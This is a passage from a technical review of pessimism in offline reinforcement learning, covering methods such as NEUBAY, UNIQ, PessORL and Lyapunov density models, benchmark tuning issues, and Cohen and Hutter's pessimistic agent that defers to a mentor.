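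The first experiment in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses a two-armed bandit with random rewards. The log contains only the known arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The researchers trained an ensemble of reward models on this log, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the known one. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always pulled the known arm. Without the penalty, the agent tried the unseen arm briefly and then committed to whichever arm looked better. It received slightly less reward than the pessimistic agent when the unseen arm was worse and much more when the unseen arm was better.

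This result depends on the values the networks happened to predict for the unseen arm. The log has no data on that arm, so the spread of predictions came from the networks' random starting weights and how they generalise. If every network had predicted a value below 0.5, the same agent would have had no reason to try the arm.

### A hundred models and long rollouts

NEUBAY, the same paper's method, applies the Bayesian rule to simulated robots. It trains 100 dynamics models on one log and treats them as equally likely. For each rollout, it picks one model at random and keeps it to the end, whereas methods like MOPO pick a new model at every step. Keeping one model makes the dynamics consistent within a rollout, so the agent can learn to infer which model it is in. The policy and the Q-network both have a memory that can span a 1,000-step episode.

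Dropping the penalty brings back inflated values, including the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues had described. NEUBAY counters this with long rollouts. If h is the agent's history and H the length of the rollout, repeated backups along it give

$$Q(h_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\;\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^{H}\,Q(h_{t+H},a_{t+H})$$

The dynamics model supplies the rewards in the sum, and only the last term is an unchecked estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, nearly all of an error in that estimate carries over to the starting value after a five-step rollout, but only 53% does after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512.

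Long rollouts help only if the model stays accurate for that long. NEUBAY rescales the features inside each network to a fixed length, which limits how far one step can move the predicted state. On a HalfCheetah dataset, predictions without this rescaling diverged within about ten steps.

NEUBAY also ends a rollout when the models disagree about a step more than they do about any recorded pair. MOReL detects unfamiliar steps in much the same way, but it then adds a large negative reward, while NEUBAY fills in the agent's own estimate of future reward. NEUBAY therefore still uses uncertainty to decide where to stop relying on the model, but it doesn't assume that what lies beyond that point is bad. By the arithmetic above, this protects the agent least when a policy goes straight to unfamiliar states, because the rollout ends early and the estimate counts almost in full.

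In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The researchers then tried a stricter threshold, which 10% of the recorded pairs exceeded. The average score on D4RL's walking and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and estimated values rose far above the real returns. The stricter threshold had made the agent rely less on the model and more on value estimates that had not been checked with rollouts. Smaller ensembles lowered the average less, to 71.6 with 20 models and 65.9 with five.

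### Where dropping the penalty helps

NEUBAY's average was lower than that of the best pessimistic method on all four benchmarks. For Adroit (a simulated robot hand) and AntMaze (a four-legged robot navigating a maze), the comparison includes only pessimistic methods that also use a dynamics model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
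| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The method with no penalty had the highest average score yet reported on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. It doesn't win overall, but it can compete on the standard robots, which is more than one would have expected from most earlier work.

Judging by the bandit, NEUBAY should do best when the log contains mostly poor behaviour. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets. On medium-quality datasets, it was among the best on 5 of 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Coverage seems to matter at least as much as the quality of behaviour, perhaps because 100 models trained on a narrow log can't represent the real alternatives well.

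Another experiment raises doubts about how much of the success comes from adapting during deployment. The researchers replaced the agent with one that sees only the current state. It averaged 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, not far below the 80.1 of the agent with memory, and scored slightly higher than that agent on NeoRL, at 66.8. These robots run in the same simulator that produced the log, so they have little to adapt to. In AntMaze, however, removing memory cut NEUBAY's average from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four mazes where it had scored at all.

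The most direct test of pessimism added the penalty back. In this test, a penalty strength of 1 subtracts 1 from the reward at a step where the models disagree as much as they do on an average recorded pair. The Adroit and AntMaze averages leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
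| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison somewhat favours the first column, because the researchers chose the other settings for the version without a penalty and then kept them. Even so, a strong penalty clearly hurts this agent on average. It lowered the score on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets and made little difference on the medium-expert ones.

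Pessimism produced large gains on some datasets that are not visible in the averages. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data, from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper's random data, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on recordings of people using the robot hand to manipulate a pen. Each dataset needed a different penalty strength. An engineer with only the Hopper medium data would have no obvious way to know that a penalty could raise the score from 54 to 106. The NEUBAY researchers themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

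### Scores that depend on testing

The NEUBAY researchers chose two settings separately for each dataset by running trained policies in the real simulator and keeping the best. The pessimistic methods they compared it with were tuned in a similar way, as was Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a different problem from the one most papers say they are solving, in which an engineer trains one policy and deploys it. In practice, many papers use a version in which she trains several policies, tries them all out, and deploys the best one.

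Picking the best policy after running them all can give a much higher score than picking one blind. Suppose someone trains a policy with each of twenty settings, and the policies' true scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of the twenty has a true score of about 79 on average, but finding it requires running all twenty policies often enough to tell which is best. Someone who has to pick one blind gets 60 on average.

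Jackson and colleagues therefore measure performance against the number of test episodes. They fix a range for each setting in advance and use it for every dataset. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from these ranges, then repeatedly give a bandit algorithm 8 of the policies to choose from. Each pull runs one policy for one episode and returns a noisy score. After every pull, they record the true average score of the policy that currently looks best.

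No algorithm did consistently well across the nine datasets. ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. Both keep the agent fairly close to its data. Outside the walking and hopping tasks, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth of ten methods and never beat plain imitation, however many test episodes the bandit had.

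The earlier model-based methods may have suffered from settings that suited only walking robots and from weak policy training, rather than from their uncertainty penalties. Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's dynamics model with ReBRAC's policy training, and the combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest.

More testing didn't always help, either. On Hopper's medium data, the expected quality of the chosen policy fell for a while as testing went on. Some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had a worse average than others but a higher best episode. In the first round of testing, each policy gets a single episode, so each additional policy tested might be a distractor that scores highest by luck.

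Most model-based methods, including NEUBAY, also get information about the real environment from the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends. In Hopper, that rule gives the agent the exact positions that count as a fall, even if the log contains few falls. Jackson and colleagues kept the rule so that their results would be comparable, but they urge others to stop using it.

Benchmark scores are hard to use as evidence for or against pessimism, partly because researchers often tune the strength of the penalty in the simulator. A high score for a pessimistic method may then show that the right amount of pessimism works well once someone has found it by experiment, but an offline agent can't experiment.

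### Putting the pessimism in the right places

In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) tries to set the amount of pessimism separately for each state. UNIQ builds on IQL, which uses a single parameter τ for all states to control how close a state's value comes to that of its best recorded action. UNIQ instead sets τ high in states where its value networks agree and low where they disagree.

Raw disagreement isn't comparable across tasks, so UNIQ rescales it with split conformal prediction. It sets aside 20% of the log and measures how badly the value networks violate the Bellman backup on each transition in it. It then chooses q so that a set share of the violations, say 90%, fall below it, and divides the disagreement at every state by q. Suppose q is 2 and τ may range from 0.5 to 0.9. If the networks disagree by 0.5 at a state, the ratio is 0.25, and with a moderately steep rule τ is about 0.83. If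 they disagree by 6, the ratio is 3 and τ is about 0.51. At the fork where left was worth 5 and right 6, the state would be worth 5.54 in the first case and 5.20 in the second.

Conformal prediction guarantees that, with at least the chosen probability, a new transition drawn from the same source as the log will violate the backup by no more than q. The guarantee doesn't cover the disagreement at any particular state, or states that only the new policy visits. Upadhyay describes q as a global scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state.

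UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL, and scored higher on every one. Methods with heavier pessimism and more computation did better, with EDAC averaging 92.9. UNIQ's lead over IQL is also uncertain. Upadhyay reran the full method on four of the datasets with a single random seed, to compare it with reduced versions, and it averaged 59.4, compared with 77.9 in the main results and 73.5 for IQL on the same datasets.

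Those single-seed runs also varied a second penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the value of the next state. On Hopper's medium data, raising the multiple from 0 to 1 improved the score from 45.4 to 54.9. On the same robot's medium-replay data, that change cut the score from 58.1 to 13.7. Hopper's medium data had also benefited from a penalty with NEUBAY. Someone must still choose this multiple for each task, so UNIQ makes only part of the pessimism adaptive.

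Adjusting pessimism to the data can also cause problems. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies agents that must handle situations related to the recorded ones by a symmetry. In its example, a two-jointed arm has to reach the centre of a circle. The agent trains with the arm's shoulder at four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and must then perform with the shoulder anywhere on the circle.

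An agent that picks the action with the highest value uses only the order of the values, so if one action is worth 6 and another 5, subtracting 100 from both doesn't change its choice. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that if the pessimistic values are the same at all four training positions, and the best action leads the others by a large enough margin, the agent will act optimally at the new positions with high probability. This holds for any amount of pessimism. They also prove that in some problems a mildly pessimistic agent whose values differ between equivalent positions is certain to do worse than a very pessimistic one whose values match. When pessimism lowers the values unevenly, the network is trained on a false pattern, which it may extend to positions it hasn't seen.

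The proofs assume infinitely wide networks that copy a given set of values, and that these values are already good enough for perfect behaviour in training, so they leave out most of offline learning. Tests with ordinary networks on the arm gave results consistent with the proofs. Above a certain level of pessimism, agents with matching values stayed close to optimal even when the pessimism was ten times the largest possible return. Agents with mismatched values never did better than those with matching values, and got worse as the pessimism grew.

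This is a problem for lower confidence bounds, which are designed to deduct more where there are fewer records. If a driver used the north aisle every day and an identical south aisle once a month, the bounds would deduct more for the south aisle. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend leaving the values unchanged and training the policy to act the same way in equivalent states. In their experiments with IQL and CQL on the arm, this worked better than adding rotated copies of the records to the log. The method requires someone to know the symmetry in advance.

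Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, put the pessimism into the agent's initial beliefs. The agent starts by assuming that every action has a low value, updates this belief using the log, and picks the action with the highest average value under the updated belief. It makes no further deduction for uncertainty.

A one-step version shows how this differs from a confidence bound. Arms A, B and C again have 400, 4 and 25 trials, with mean rewards of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.60, and single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent initially believes that each arm is worth about −3, with a standard deviation of 1. After the update, A is worth 0.70, B 0.67 and C 0.56, so the agent picks A. An arm with no records stays at −3. If the initial belief had been −1, B would be worth 0.79 and the agent would pick it. The influence of the initial belief fades roughly in proportion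 to 1/n as the number of records n grows, while a confidence margin shrinks only as 1/√n.

Valdettaro and colleagues prove that with a low enough initial mean and a large enough initial variance, every action whose value the data determine ranks above every action whose value they don't. The estimates of the values that the data determine are also nearly exact, so the agent doesn't undervalue those actions. The proof covers only environments with no randomness and a finite number of states. A version for deep networks adds one term to the training loss of a standard algorithm. It beat comparable methods that don't use ensembles on D4RL's robot tasks.

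NEUBAY and the agent from Valdettaro and colleagues both maximise average reward across the environments they consider possible. But NEUBAY's beliefs about an unseen arm are whatever its 100 networks happen to predict, while Valdettaro and colleagues deliberately choose pessimistic ones. Averaging over possibilities therefore doesn't in itself make an agent less pessimistic. That depends on the beliefs it starts with, and logged data can't determine what those should be for an arm the data doesn't contain.

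### When learning resumes

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an agent will keep learning after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to improve, even if it performs somewhat worse at first. If pessimism has reduced the probability of a good action to one in a thousand, the agent will try it about once in a thousand visits to that state and may never learn that it is good. The paper cites evidence that online training of language models often reweights behaviours the model already has and seldom reliably discovers new ones.

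Ni and Jain both worked on NEUBAY, and their position paper relies on its results. Ni and colleagues concede that some pessimism may still be necessary, that inflated values return when it is removed, and that where online experience is easy to collect, one can train online with the old log mixed in. They also note that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an offline agent improves with further interaction. They propose scoring agents over several episodes, in environments that sometimes differ from the one in the log.

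Too much pessimism can also make an agent worse when it starts to learn online. Suppose CQL estimates the current policy's value as 2 when it is really 5. The agent tries another action, finds that its value is 3, and switches to it, which lowers the agent's return by 2. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by stopping CQL from pushing values below those of a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy. The agent stays pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, but its values are on a realistic scale when online learning begins.

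The more recent *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* proposes HiP3, a method that waits until the agent is online to choose how pessimistic to be. The best attitude to risk had depended on whether the task changed, so HiP3 trains a pool of policies offline, each with a different balance between predicted reward and model uncertainty. Once the agent is online, a bandit algorithm uses the current state to pick which policy from a shortlist will act, then uses the reward to improve its later picks. Only the policy that acted receives further training.

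The table gives average scores over twelve D4RL datasets after 100,000 online steps. In the changed tasks, the researchers altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards. MBPO is a model-based method that started with no offline data.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |

On average, MBPO, which had never seen the log, overtook Cal-QL, which had trained on it pessimistically, even when the task was the same. A good log still helped. On the medium-expert datasets with an unchanged task, Cal-QL averaged 105, compared with 93 for HiP3 and 72 for MBPO. Pessimism may not be the main reason for the overall gap, since HiP3 and MBPO use dynamics models and Cal-QL doesn't, and Cal-QL ran with default settings. HiP3 also had an advantage because it ranked its pool using trial runs in the new task that weren't counted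 as online steps. When the researchers replaced those runs with a ranking based only on data, HiP3's average on four of the changed tasks fell from 82.1 to 78.4.

A comparison within HiP3 is better evidence for keeping several policies with different attitudes to risk. When a single policy replaced the pool and the online training stayed the same, the average score was lower in all twelve changed tasks. But HiP3, like earlier methods, still gets worse for a while when online training begins. That dip could matter more than the final score in a hospital or a school, where the reason for learning offline was to avoid early mistakes.

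## Does a pessimistically trained agent stay on familiar ground once deployed?

MOReL, MOPO and CQL apply their pessimism only during training. The finished policy usually runs without a detector for unfamiliar states, so it outputs an action in them just as it does in familiar ones.

Pessimism in training affects which route the robot chooses, but the robot can still slip off that route on a wet floor or be pushed off it by a forklift. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the robot being knocked somewhere the driver never went, the chance of this happening at least once in a 1,000-step trip is 63%.

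### Agents trained on the wrong reward

An experiment with deliberately wrong rewards shows how strongly pessimism can affect an agent's choice of route. Li and colleagues, who proved that agents trained with methods like MOReL rarely leave the data, replaced the rewards in the D4RL datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained agents on the altered data and scored them by the true reward.

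The table gives the scores for ATAC (adversarially trained actor-critic). ATAC trains its value function to assign the agent's policy as low a value as possible relative to the recorded actions, while still roughly satisfying the Bellman backup on the logged data.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
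| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium data, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one. Hopper's true reward is 1 for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated reward penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forward, yet the agent trained on it stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, while the logged runs lasted 457.

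### Why the reward can matter so little

Li and colleagues call the cause a survival instinct. A pessimistic agent gives a low value to any route that leaves the recorded states, so it prefers routes that keep it among them indefinitely. If the only such routes are good ones, the agent behaves well whatever the reward.

Suppose the warehouse log contains a loop past the delivery points, which the driver circled for hours at a true reward of 0.5 a step. It also contains an aisle where a supervisor stopped every run after two steps, with no reward, so the agent has no data on states beyond that point. At a discount factor of 0.9, the negated reward makes the loop worth −5. If the agent values the unknown states at −10, as MOReL does with a penalty of 1, entering the aisle is worth 0.81 × −10, or −8.1. The agent then drives the delivery loop, even though its reward penalises deliveries. If it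 values the unknown states at only −5, the aisle is worth about −4.1, and the agent goes there instead.

An imitating agent would enter the aisle as often as the driver did, because every step into it is a recorded action. Li and colleagues found the same difference in a grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Every recorded run that touched lava ended early. An agent trained with Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while an imitating agent failed.

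In the formal version, the agent maximises the reward in its data, r̃, under a constraint that nobody wrote down:

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

Here c is 1 for a state-action pair that cannot appear in the data and 0 otherwise. The proof shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent does nearly as well as possible for every reward function that agrees with the data, including one that heavily penalises every pair outside the data. Maximising this penalised reward amounts to solving the constrained problem.

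The other ingredient is a condition on the data. Li and colleagues call a data distribution 1/ε-positively biased for a class of rewards if

$$\max_{\tilde r}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]\le\epsilon+O(\delta)\quad\text{for every }\delta\ge0$$

where J without a subscript is the true return and Π_r̃(δ) contains the policies that solve the constrained problem to within δ. In other words, no wrong reward in the class can make an agent that stays within the data lose much more than ε. Data from the best policy alone have an infinite bias, because the only way to stay within them is to act as that policy does. Poor data can also have a strong bias if the longer runs are the better ones. This is the case for most Hopper and Walker2d datasets, because a run ends when the robot falls.

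Given enough pessimism and data with a positive bias, the theorem limits both the loss in true return and the chance of leaving the data. The second limit applies to a discounted sum of probabilities, which simplifies to E[γ^T], where T is the first step at which the policy reaches a state outside the data. MOReL's theorem uses a similar quantity. This second limit is a weak guarantee for long trips. At a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.01 would allow the robot to leave the data on every trip, as long as it stayed inside for 459 steps first. The theorem also counts a state as inside the data if the behaviour policy had any chance of visiting it, so a state inside the data can still be unfamiliar.

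### Where the effect fails

HalfCheetah can't fall, and all its recorded runs last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't favour good runs. Agents trained with the wrong rewards scored close to imitation on the medium data. They scored well below the recorded average on the medium-expert data, where an agent can survive at almost any speed.

The medium-replay data for Hopper also contain many ways to survive. Li and colleagues trained PSPI, a practical version of Xie and colleagues' method, on these data with the negated reward. The robot stayed up for all 1,000 steps but scored 31.0, compared with 101.4 under the true reward. A score of 31 is about what Hopper earns for standing still throughout a run, so the agent had learned to survive without learning the task. A broader log raises the best return an agent can achieve with the right reward, but it also makes a wrong reward more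 harmful.

On Walker2d's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the three wrong ones. The wrong rewards may not be the cause, because CQL scored just 2.1 with the true reward when the transitions in which the robot falls were deleted. Li and colleagues had made the same deletions for all the wrong-reward tests on Hopper and Walker2d, because a recorded fall would count as a familiar way for a run to end. With the true reward, ATAC scored 86.8 before the deletions and 86.4 after. Li and colleagues suggest that training without recorded endings had made CQL's value estimates unstable.

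Li and colleagues' tuning also helped the wrong-reward agents. For each dataset and each version of the reward, they tried up to four pessimism settings and kept the one with the best true score, which someone who had only a wrong reward could not have done. For ATAC, the chosen setting was one of the two most pessimistic on 14 of 15 datasets with the negated reward, compared with 8 of 15 with the true reward.

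Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Averaged over the tasks, ATAC succeeded 73% of the time with the true reward, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones, while imitation succeeded 71% of the time. The reward made little difference on average. The survival instinct also made little difference on average, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. With the negated reward, ATAC inserted a peg 92% of the time, compared with 58% for imitation, but picked an object out of a bin 37% of the time, compared with 72% for imitation. Li and colleagues made these datasets favourable by ending each run as soon as it succeeded. In the original benchmark, successful and failed runs all last 500 steps, so the data generally have no positive bias.

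### When the data set the behaviour

If the data can determine behaviour this strongly, an engineer can make an agent safer by choosing its training data. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated driving and pushing tasks that assign a cost to unsafe steps. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest, without cost labels. ATAC kept its total cost within the limit of about 34 on 9 datasets. The best specialised method for each dataset, which was trained with cost labels, did so on 7.

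The remaining data contained no costs, so any cost an agent incurred in the tests came from a transition unlike those it had trained on. Total cost is therefore a rough measure of how often the agent left the data. On the four tasks that involve driving in a circle, ATAC's total cost ranged from about 96 to 204. Some agents that met the cost limit came very close to it, so they had also left the data repeatedly. Removing unsafe records made the agents safer in many tasks but didn't keep them within the remaining records.

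The same effect makes bad habits in the data hard to correct. Suppose the driver never delivered to one of the warehouse's tenants. An engineer could relabel the log with a large reward for serving that tenant, but the log contains no route there, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not try an unrecorded route. Li and colleagues warn that an agent can pick up social biases from its data in this way, and that changing the reward can't easily remove them.

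It also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a method can do well on Hopper without making much use of the reward. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also training every method on wrong rewards. They estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the best achievable return by how far the worst agent trained on wrong rewards falls short of it. If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give a bias of 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's.

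### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

The survival instinct helps an agent avoid unfamiliar states, but a robot that a forklift has pushed into the cold store needs to get back. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, tried to make this happen by extending CQL, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions only in recorded states. Their method, PessORL, adds a second penalty to the training loss:

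$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\phi}[V(s)]-\mathbb E_{s\sim D}[V(s)]\Big)$$

V(s) is the average Q-value of the agent's actions in state s, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution d^φ puts more weight on states where the predictions of an ensemble of dynamics models differ, especially those with high values. The penalty term lowers values in those states and raises them in recorded ones, which is meant to draw the agent back towards the data.

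To test recovery from unfamiliar states, Li, Tang and colleagues recorded about 1,000 expert trips through a maze, all from the same start to the same goal. They then placed the trained agents at random points in the maze, often far from the recorded route. In both mazes tested, PessORL earned more reward than CQL, imitation and the other methods. This is direct evidence that the penalty can help an agent that starts in unfamiliar territory, though it comes from two simple mazes with three random seeds each. In a maze, the ensemble's members disagreed most where data were sparse, but Li, Tang and colleagues don't expect this disagreement to be as precise in problems with many dimensions.

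On 16 D4RL datasets for walking robots, PessORL averaged 61.6 and CQL 55.1. The largest gain was on a four-legged robot's medium dataset, from 51.3 to 85.3. These robots start each test in their usual positions, so the scores don't measure recovery from unfamiliar states.

The reason the agent should find its way back is less clear. The Bellman backups in PessORL still use only recorded transitions, so the agent isn't trained on which action leads from the cold store to the hall. In the version for continuous actions, the policy network also trains only on recorded states. Lower values in the cold store don't indicate where the door is, so any ability to find it must come from how the networks generalise. Generalising may be easier in a maze, where nearby positions often call for similar moves.

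The theory doesn't settle the question either. One theorem states that if ε is large enough, the average value over the penalised states is below the average over recorded ones, but this doesn't rank individual states or actions. Another guarantees that PessORL's values never exceed the true ones, assuming exact knowledge of rewards and transitions, but only if ε is small enough relative to CQL's penalty strength α.

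That second condition is hardest to meet in the states that PessORL was designed for. Suppose the agent's policy differs from the driver's as much as it did at the fork, where χ² was 2.25, and that d^φ gives a certain state a probability of 1%. If the state makes up 0.1% of the log, ε can be at most 0.077α. If it makes up 0.001%, the limit drops to 0.0007α. For a state missing from the log, the limit is zero, so the theorem allows no penalty.

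### Checking the way ahead while the robot runs

Another approach keeps a constraint in place after deployment. A simple version fits a density model, which estimates how common each state-action pair is in the data, and forbids actions whose density is below a threshold. But a common action can lead to a place where every available action is rare. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replaced the density of the next action with the lowest density that the agent will have to pass through later, if it does its best to stay within the data:

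$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge0}\;\big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

P is the data density, so a low G means the agent can stay among common state-action pairs forever. In a deterministic environment, if an action satisfies G ≤ −log c, some sequence of later actions keeps P at or above c at every step. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller can keep a system near a resting point. Here the controller keeps the system near the data instead.

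An example by Kang and colleagues shows what the density model misses. A robot on a line earns 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. Suppose the log covers ten steps in each direction, and each of these moves makes up 1/22 of the records. At the left end, the driver always kept the robot still, and this action makes up another 1/22. At the right end, he tried a thousand different actions, each making up 1/22,000 of the records.

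A planner that looks ten steps ahead and requires a density of at least 1/22 goes right, since all ten steps meet that threshold. After that, it can't turn back without leaving the data, because the driver never went left from there. At the end, every action has a density a thousand times below the threshold. G rules out the first step right, so a planner using G goes left and can stay within the data indefinitely. Looking further ahead would solve this case, but the same problem can occur just beyond any fixed number of steps.

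The size of the region where an agent can stay depends on how the data was collected. Kang and colleagues computed G for a simple system that spirals away from its centre unless a controller intervenes. Only a tiny part of the densest region was safe to remain in when the data came from random actions, but most of that region was safe when the data came from a controller that kept correcting the drift. For the same reason, logs from a driver who regularly recovers from small mistakes should be more useful.

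In practice, an agent has to learn G from the log, with a backup much like the one in Q-learning:

$$G(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\;\gamma\min_{a'}G(s',a')\Big\}$$

The backup picks the action with the lowest G, so an underestimate can make an unrecorded action look safe. This is the same problem that pessimism was meant to solve. Kang and colleagues therefore add a penalty from CQL, with the sign reversed so that it raises G for unfamiliar actions.

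The discount factor also weakens the guarantee over time. Even if the agent learns G without error, the guaranteed density after t steps is c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ. With c at 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed density is about three in a million after 100 steps and about one in a quadrillion after 200. Without a discount, the guarantee doesn't fade like this, but limiting the learning errors requires an extra assumption, which a stable system may satisfy. Replanning at every step renews the guarantee, as long as the planner can still find an action that meets the constraint.

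Kang and colleagues tested a planner with this constraint on Hopper, on a simulated lunar lander and on SimGlucose, which simulates blood sugar in patients with diabetes. On each task, it averaged more reward than planners that used a density model, disagreement among dynamics models or no constraint. Kang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method after testing several. Hopper fell over with a loose threshold, stood still with a strict one and hopped to its target with one in between.

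In these tests, Kang and colleagues used the failure rate as a proxy for how far the agents strayed from the states in their data, because in most of those states the robot was upright or the patient's blood sugar was safe. But a robot can reach unfamiliar states without falling, and the data could include some falls.

G is also of little help after a push. Suppose the robot is already in the cold store, where the density is lower than anywhere on the way out. G depends only on the lowest density along the route, which the robot has already reached. An action that leads straight to the door then gets the same G as an equally rare action that keeps the robot circling in the cold store forever. An engineer would need a separate rule here, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

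## Can pessimism keep a capable agent within known bounds?

A capable agent may find ways of earning reward that its designers never considered and so couldn't write a rule against. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that plans for the worst world it still finds plausible. When a mentor, such as a human operator, might do much better than that plan, the agent may let the mentor choose the action. Unlike an offline agent, it keeps learning while it acts.

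### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a list of world models. Each is a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it with every observation. At each step, it collects the most probable models until together they hold more than a share β of the probability. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

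$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$$

Here 𝓜^β is the collected set, and V is the policy's discounted future reward in the world model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot knows one corridor well and has never taken a shortcut:

| World model | Probability | Value of the corridor | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is clear | 90% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
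| The shortcut is slow | 6% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The shortcut's floor gives way | 4% | 0.5 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, the set contains only the first two models. The shortcut is worth at least 0.6 in both, so the robot takes it. At β = 0.97, the set also includes the third model, which lowers the shortcut's worst-case value to 0, so the robot stays in the corridor.

A robot that always stayed in the corridor would learn nothing about the shortcut, so the agent needs a mentor. At each step, the agent draws a world model and a mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It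 also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

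### Events that have never happened

The safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as the robot starting a fire. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ. The proof uses a doctored copy of μ that matches it exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The constant c_E is the copy's prior probability divided by that of μ.

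The collapsing floor in the table is a copy of this kind. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the copy. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the agent's set, and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another action, or defers if every action has a worst-case value of 0. The designers don't have to think of E in advance.

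The required β can be extremely close to 1, though. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can raise w(μ), the probability of the true model, but it leaves c_E unchanged. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program, an event that takes 100 bits to describe has a c_E of about 10⁻³⁰. Even with the true model nearly certain, β must then be within about 10⁻³² of 1 for the same guarantee.

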